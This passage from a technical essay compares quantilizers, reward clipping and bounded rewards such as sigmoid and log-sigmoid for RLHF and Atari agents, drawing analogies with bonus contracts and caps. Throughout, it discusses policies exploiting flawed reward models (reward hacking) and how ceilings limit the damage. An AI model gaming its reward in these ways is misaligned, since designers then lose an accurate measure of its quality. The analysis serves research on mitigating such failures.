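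Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a quantilizer on a language model. The closest evidence comes from recent experiments with best-of-n, which confirm that the right amount of selection varies widely. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, while a version that scored answers more pessimistically kept improving. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a case on the same problems where the best n for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was 1. Any selection with the reward model used there lowered accuracy, so a quantilizer using the same scores would probably have lowered it too.

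Khalaf and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the proxy matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, picking at random with a well-chosen preference for higher scores gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 upwards. This supports choosing less greedily, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still draw half its answers from the misjudged 5%. A designer could also discard the top answers, but would then lose any excellent ones among them.

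### A bonus for passing a threshold

The contract most like a quantilizer pays a fixed bonus when measured output passes a threshold. Neither favors a score far above the threshold over one just above it. But a person who wants the bonus looks for the easiest way to get it, while a quantilizer picks at random among the actions that pass, in proportion to how common each already was.

Suppose that out of 1,000 teachers on a fixed salary, 90 get their classes above a certain test score by teaching well, one does it by correcting pupils' answers, and 909 fall short. Drawing at random from the 91 who pass would select the cheat about 1% of the time. If the district offers a bonus for passing, the other 909 now have a reason to pass. Correcting answers takes an evening, while better teaching takes a year, so even though cheating was rare under the fixed salary, it could become far more than ten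 times as common under the bonus.

Hiring is a closer parallel to quantilization than pay is. A district that hires at random from the top tenth of applicants by past scores gets the quantilizer's guarantee, as long as the applicants didn't know about the rule when they earned those scores. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* discusses hiring teachers and raises the possibility that all of them exploit the metric as far as they can. The guarantee would then be worthless, because even a teacher chosen at random from all the applicants would be exploiting the metric.

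Quantilization also fails to balance measured and unmeasured work the way the best piece rate does. In the earlier example, the measured quality x and the unmeasured quality y are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the average x by 2.03 and lowers the average y by 1.01. If a unit of each is worth 1, true value rises by 1.01, and a smaller q would raise it further. If a unit of y is instead worth 3, true value falls by 1.01, and not selecting at all would be best. As with the exponential tilt, no intermediate setting is best in either case.

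### Contracts for an uncertain principal

Contracts designed for robustness provide a better case for an economic justification. Some contract theorists assume that the principal knows only a few of the agent's options, and look for the contract with the best guaranteed result.

Suppose a shop owner cares only about sales and pays her manager a share of them. She knows he could run the shop in the usual way, with sales of 100 at a personal cost of 4, but she doesn't know what else he might do. If his share is 20%, running the shop as usual leaves him 16. He will choose something else only if it leaves him at least as much, so sales must be at least 80, and the owner keeps at least 64. With a 10% share she can be sure of only 54, and with a 50% share only 46. For a share α, her guarantee is

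(1 − α) × (100 − 4/α)

which is highest at α = 0.2.

This reasoning has the same form as the quantilizer's guarantee, in which the proxy score falls by k/q. In both cases, someone who cannot list the dangers chooses a setting by its worst outcome, and the possible damage grows with the reciprocal of that setting. The owner relies on a known option that the manager could always take, much as the designer relies on a base distribution whose average harm is tolerable.

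But the two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about how strong the incentive should be. An owner who doesn't know the manager's options has a reason not to make his share too small, because he would then have little to lose by doing something that ruins sales. A designer who doesn't know the proxy's errors has a reason to select less strongly. The owner can rely on a strong incentive because sales are all she cares about, while the designer needs protection from the proxy's omissions and errors.

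## Reward clipping and other ceilings on reward

A quantilizer ignores how far a score lies above its threshold. Reward clipping has much the same effect but caps the reward itself, so an answer that scores 1,000 gets no more reward than one that just reaches the cap. Many designers also set a lower limit.

Engineers also use the word "clipping" for two techniques that don't change the reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm for RLHF, clips the ratio between each token's probability after an update and its probability before. In a common setting, PPO's objective stops increasing once a good token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient that is too large.

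Both techniques limit the size of a single step, but many small steps can still lead to an exploit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used both with PPO and a small KL penalty. With no limit on the reward, the trained policy lost almost every comparison with its starting policy.

### Atari games

Reward clipping became common with DQN, a program that Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015. It learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) traces clipping in Atari research back to at least 2015.

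Games award points on very different scales. A reward in Pong is never larger than 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that doubling the future points a neural network has to predict quadruples the size of the updates to its lower layers, so a learning rate that suits Pong is far too high for Ms. Pac-Man. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

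*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows the same difficulty in Catch, a much simpler game. A standard learning algorithm scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards but only 0.002 when every reward was a thousand times larger, although the best way to play was the same.

Clipping solves this problem but changes the goal. Most rewards in Atari games are larger than 1, so after clipping nearly all of them are equal, and the agent learns to collect as many rewards as it can, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN received the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet.

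van Hasselt and colleagues proposed rescaling the rewards instead. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network has to predict and uses them to put every game on a similar scale. Whenever these figures change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions in actual points stay the same. With Pop-Art in place of clipping, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games, and the median difference in score was close to zero.

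In some games, the clipped agent did better. In Time Pilot, the agent with Pop-Art quickly shot the mothership, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so learning from the real scores led the agent with Pop-Art to favor the quick points over a higher total.

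*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games and reported its median score as a percentage of human level. Without PopArt's rescaling, the agent scored about 60% with clipped rewards and close to zero with unclipped rewards. With rescaling, it scored 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Clipping thus mainly kept learning stable, and rescaling could largely replace it.

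The economic argument does not apply to reward clipping, because the designers wanted a high game score and could measure it perfectly. Clipping therefore replaced an accurate reward with a less accurate one.

### A ceiling with a KL penalty

A ceiling has a different use when the reward is an imperfect proxy. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and M, and training finds the exponential tilt, which multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(M/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, and it is at least 1 because no reward is negative. So for every output,

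π(y) ≤ π0(y) × exp(M/β)

No output can become more than exp(M/β) times as likely, and no kind of harm can grow by more than the same factor. A quantilizer has a limit of the same form, with 1/q in place of exp(M/β). Taking the logarithm of the factor shows that the KL divergence is at most M/β nats. If M is 1 and β is 0.43, the factor is about ten.

A reward ceiling of M also removes the danger of heavy-tailed errors that *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes. A policy that gives extreme answers 1% of the time gains at most 0.01 × M from them.

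In the running example, ordinary answers score 0, good ones 1 and exploits 3. The table shows true value with no ceiling and with ceilings of 2 and 1.

| Pressure a | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −3.58 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −4.97 | −2.67 | 0.88 |
| 10 | −5.00 | −4.98 | 0.93 |

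With a ceiling of 1, good answers and exploits earn the same reward, so training preserves the reference policy's ratio of 90 good answers to every exploit. True value rises toward 0.93 as ordinary answers disappear. More optimization pressure never lowers true value, so the designer doesn't need to find the right β. A ceiling of 2 only delays the harm, because exploits still earn more than good answers.

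At very high pressure, the ceiling of 1 gives the same policy as a quantilizer with q = 0.091, since 9.1% of the reference policy's answers score at least 1. But the ceiling is a fixed score, whereas the quantilizer uses a fixed share of outputs. If a question is so hard that the reference policy never answers it well, only exploits reach the ceiling, so at high pressure the policy with the ceiling gives only exploits. The quantilizer would still give them only about 1% of the time.

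### Where the ceiling fails

A ceiling of 1 gives a good result only if exploits are rare. Suppose they make up 5% of the reference policy's answers, with 9% good answers and 86% ordinary ones. High pressure then leads to 64% good answers and 36% exploits, for a true value of −1.14. That is better than −5, the limit without a ceiling, but worse than the −0.16 the policy had before training. True value falls from the first step, so the designer should not train on this reward. With 9% good answers, the limit under the ceiling is positive only if fewer than 1.8% of the reference policy's answers are exploits.

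A ceiling can also erase the difference in reward between excellent answers and good ones. If the rare answer that scores 3 has a true value of 5, the average true value approaches 5 when training has no ceiling, but only 1.04 when the ceiling is 1. The same problem arose in Ms. Pac-Man, where the high reward for eating ghosts was deserved.

To set a ceiling, a designer needs to know roughly where scores stop being reliable. If the ceiling is too high, exploits still earn more than good answers, and if it is too low, adequate and excellent answers earn the same. In the example, any ceiling above 0 and up to 1 leads to the same limit, though reaching it takes more pressure when the ceiling is lower.

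### Bounded rewards for language models

The scores of a reward model have no natural upper limit, and the same score can mean different things for different prompts. Fu and colleagues deal with both problems by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and passing the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

An answer that scores the same as the reference answer earns a reward of 0.5. One that scores two points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores five points higher earns 0.993. If score differences have their usual meaning in the reward model, this reward is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference answer.

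They trained a policy with 2 billion parameters for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. The table shows how often another language model chose the trained policy's answers over the starting policy's, after adjusting for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to lie between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
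| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The ceiling on the clipped reward could move, because it rises with the running mean of the policy's scores. The clipped reward's failure therefore doesn't necessarily count against fixed ceilings. In separate runs with fixed ceilings, lower ceilings reduced overoptimization, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

The table also compares the methods at a single moment, when some policies had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so a developer who stops training early can be less precise about when to stop.

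Fu and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the reward. One, close to the reason in Atari games, is that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. The other reason is that high scores are unreliable. The reward model's estimated preference for the policy's answers followed the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but less closely above that.

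Their experiments with GRPO, which has no critic, help separate the two reasons. The sigmoid generally made less difference under GRPO than under PPO, and the final win rate for a Qwen policy was about 0.81 with it and 0.84 without. This suggests that much of the benefit under PPO came from a more stable critic. But for a Llama policy, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unlimited reward and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. An unstable critic can't explain that difference, so unreliable high scores probably matter too.

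The exp(M/β) bound explains little of this. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the value in the main experiments, an output could become up to exp(200) times as likely. The protection has to come from the flat top of the sigmoid, and a smooth ceiling like this protects good answers only if they already score near the top. The ideal tilt would multiply the probability of an exploit with an enormous score by about 3.8 times as much as that of an answer five points above the reference, but by more than 20 billion times as much as that of an answer two points above it.

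**Log-sigmoid rewards.** *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies the log-sigmoid function to the reward model's score because improvements to an answer have diminishing returns. If the score is the log-odds that an answer is good, the transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that it is good. Once that probability is near 1, a higher score adds little reward. The transformed reward never exceeds 0 but has no lower limit.

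The log-sigmoid transformation is useful when a designer adds up rewards for several qualities. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 2 for each. The first answer has the higher plain total (5 against 4), but the second has the higher total after the transformation (−0.25 against −0.70). A ceiling on each reward stops a policy from making up for poor safety with extreme helpfulness. Much the same danger arises in multitask theory, but here the designer has a score for both qualities.

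A lower limit on reward can also matter. *LongR* (2026) trains language models to reason about long documents with a reward that cannot exceed 1 but can fall without limit. Clipping the reward at −1 raised the score on a test of long-document questions from 36.23% to 36.98%, with small gains on all five subsets.

### The best reward under a ceiling

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward a designer should use when the reward must lie between 0 and B and the policy will be the base model exponentially tilted by that reward. The paper assumes that the designer can measure the user's true utility, but using that utility as the reward is usually not best. Suppose a language model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, rewards of 1 and 2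 raise the probability of the neutral answer to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

Their theorem shows that the best reward gives B to outputs whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to outputs below it, where the threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy. This follows from the covariance rule, which implies that making an output more common helps whenever that output is better than the current average. The designer should therefore give every such output the largest reward the ceiling allows.

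The theorem assumes a perfect measure, so it cannot explain why a ceiling is needed, and the rule can be dangerous with a proxy. In the running example, suppose the designer treats the proxy score as utility. When B/β is small, good answers and exploits both earn B, as with a ceiling of 1. But the average proxy score rises with B/β and passes 1 when B/β exceeds about 6.1. The threshold is then higher than a good answer's score, so only exploits earn the reward.

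In their experiments, Wang, Lin and colleagues used methods that adjust a fixed language model's token probabilities as it writes, rather than training a policy. In one method, a reward model scores each candidate for the next token. When the researchers increased the weight on these scores, the average score rose, but GPT-4 rated the answers as good as or better than the original model's in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping the reward per token at 2 prevented this decline at every weight they tried.

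Their proof that a ceiling keeps the policy close to the original model gives only weak support for this result. The proof limits KL divergence to B/β per token, and this limit adds up over the answer. For 128 tokens, a ceiling of B = 2 and β = 0.5, the total is 512 nats, which is too loose to explain why the cap worked.

In other tests, plain capping raised the reward model's average score from 3.26 to 3.29 with one method and lowered it from 3.10 to 2.96 with another. A smooth version of the all-or-nothing reward reached 3.40 and 3.37, respectively. These scores come from the same reward model that guided the answers, so they can't be used to judge whether capping protects quality. Comparisons by GPT-4 also favoured the all-or-nothing approach, but its average of about 67% against the uncapped methods overstates its advantage because ties counted in its favour.

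### Capped bonuses

A ceiling on reward resembles a capped bonus more than a low piece rate. A salesperson whose commission stops at 50 sales a month has a full incentive to make the 50th sale and none to make the 51st. A low piece rate weakens the incentive for every sale.

The multitask argument can still justify a cap. In the quadratic contract example with q = 1 and no risk, the best piece rate of 0.5 led the agent to add 0.67 units of measured effort. A piece rate of 1 that stops after 0.67 units has the same effect, because the agent stops adding measured effort at the cap.

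The builder neglects care if he is offered even a tiny hourly bonus for speed, so capping the bonus works better than lowering its rate. If the bonus stops after two hours, he has no financial reason to spend the other six on speed. If he follows the homeowner's wishes, he spends those hours on care, as he would under a fixed salary.

This reason applies only partly to training. Outputs that reach the ceiling keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, much as the builder divides his remaining hours as the homeowner asks. But a cap in the quadratic example also prevents excessive effort, and a policy has no cost of effort. In the earlier example with normally distributed qualities, if a unit of each is worth 1, a higher ceiling allows a higher true value, as more pressure did.

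Wang, Lin and colleagues compare their limit of B to the limits on payment in many contracts. An employer may limit a bonus because she has to pay it, but a reward of any size costs a designer nothing.

Paul Healy found in 1985 that managers whose bonuses had reached their cap tended to choose accounting entries that moved reported profit into later years, when it could still increase their bonuses. A policy that receives one reward for one answer can't shift reward from one period to another, but an agent that collects many capped rewards can do something similar by preferring several small rewards to one large one, as the clipped agent did in Time Pilot.

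Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave a different argument for caps in *Bonus Culture* (2016). In their model, firms compete for talented staff by offering ever larger performance bonuses, which draw effort away from work that is hard to measure, such as managing risk. A legal cap on bonuses can help restore the balance, although it may cause distortions of its own. This reason for a cap doesn't apply to a policy in training, which can't leave for a better offer as an employee can.

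An employer may have a simpler reason for a cap, which applies much more directly to training. If a class's average score jumps by 40 points in a year, a school district may reasonably suspect that somebody changed students' answers. A bonus that stops growing after a 10-point gain still rewards good teaching but pays nothing extra for an implausible gain. Similarly, a designer can cap reward at the score above which a flaw in the reward model becomes a more likely explanation than a better answer. The designer can raise the cap as the reward model becomes more reliable at high scores, even if the model still leaves out much of what users value.
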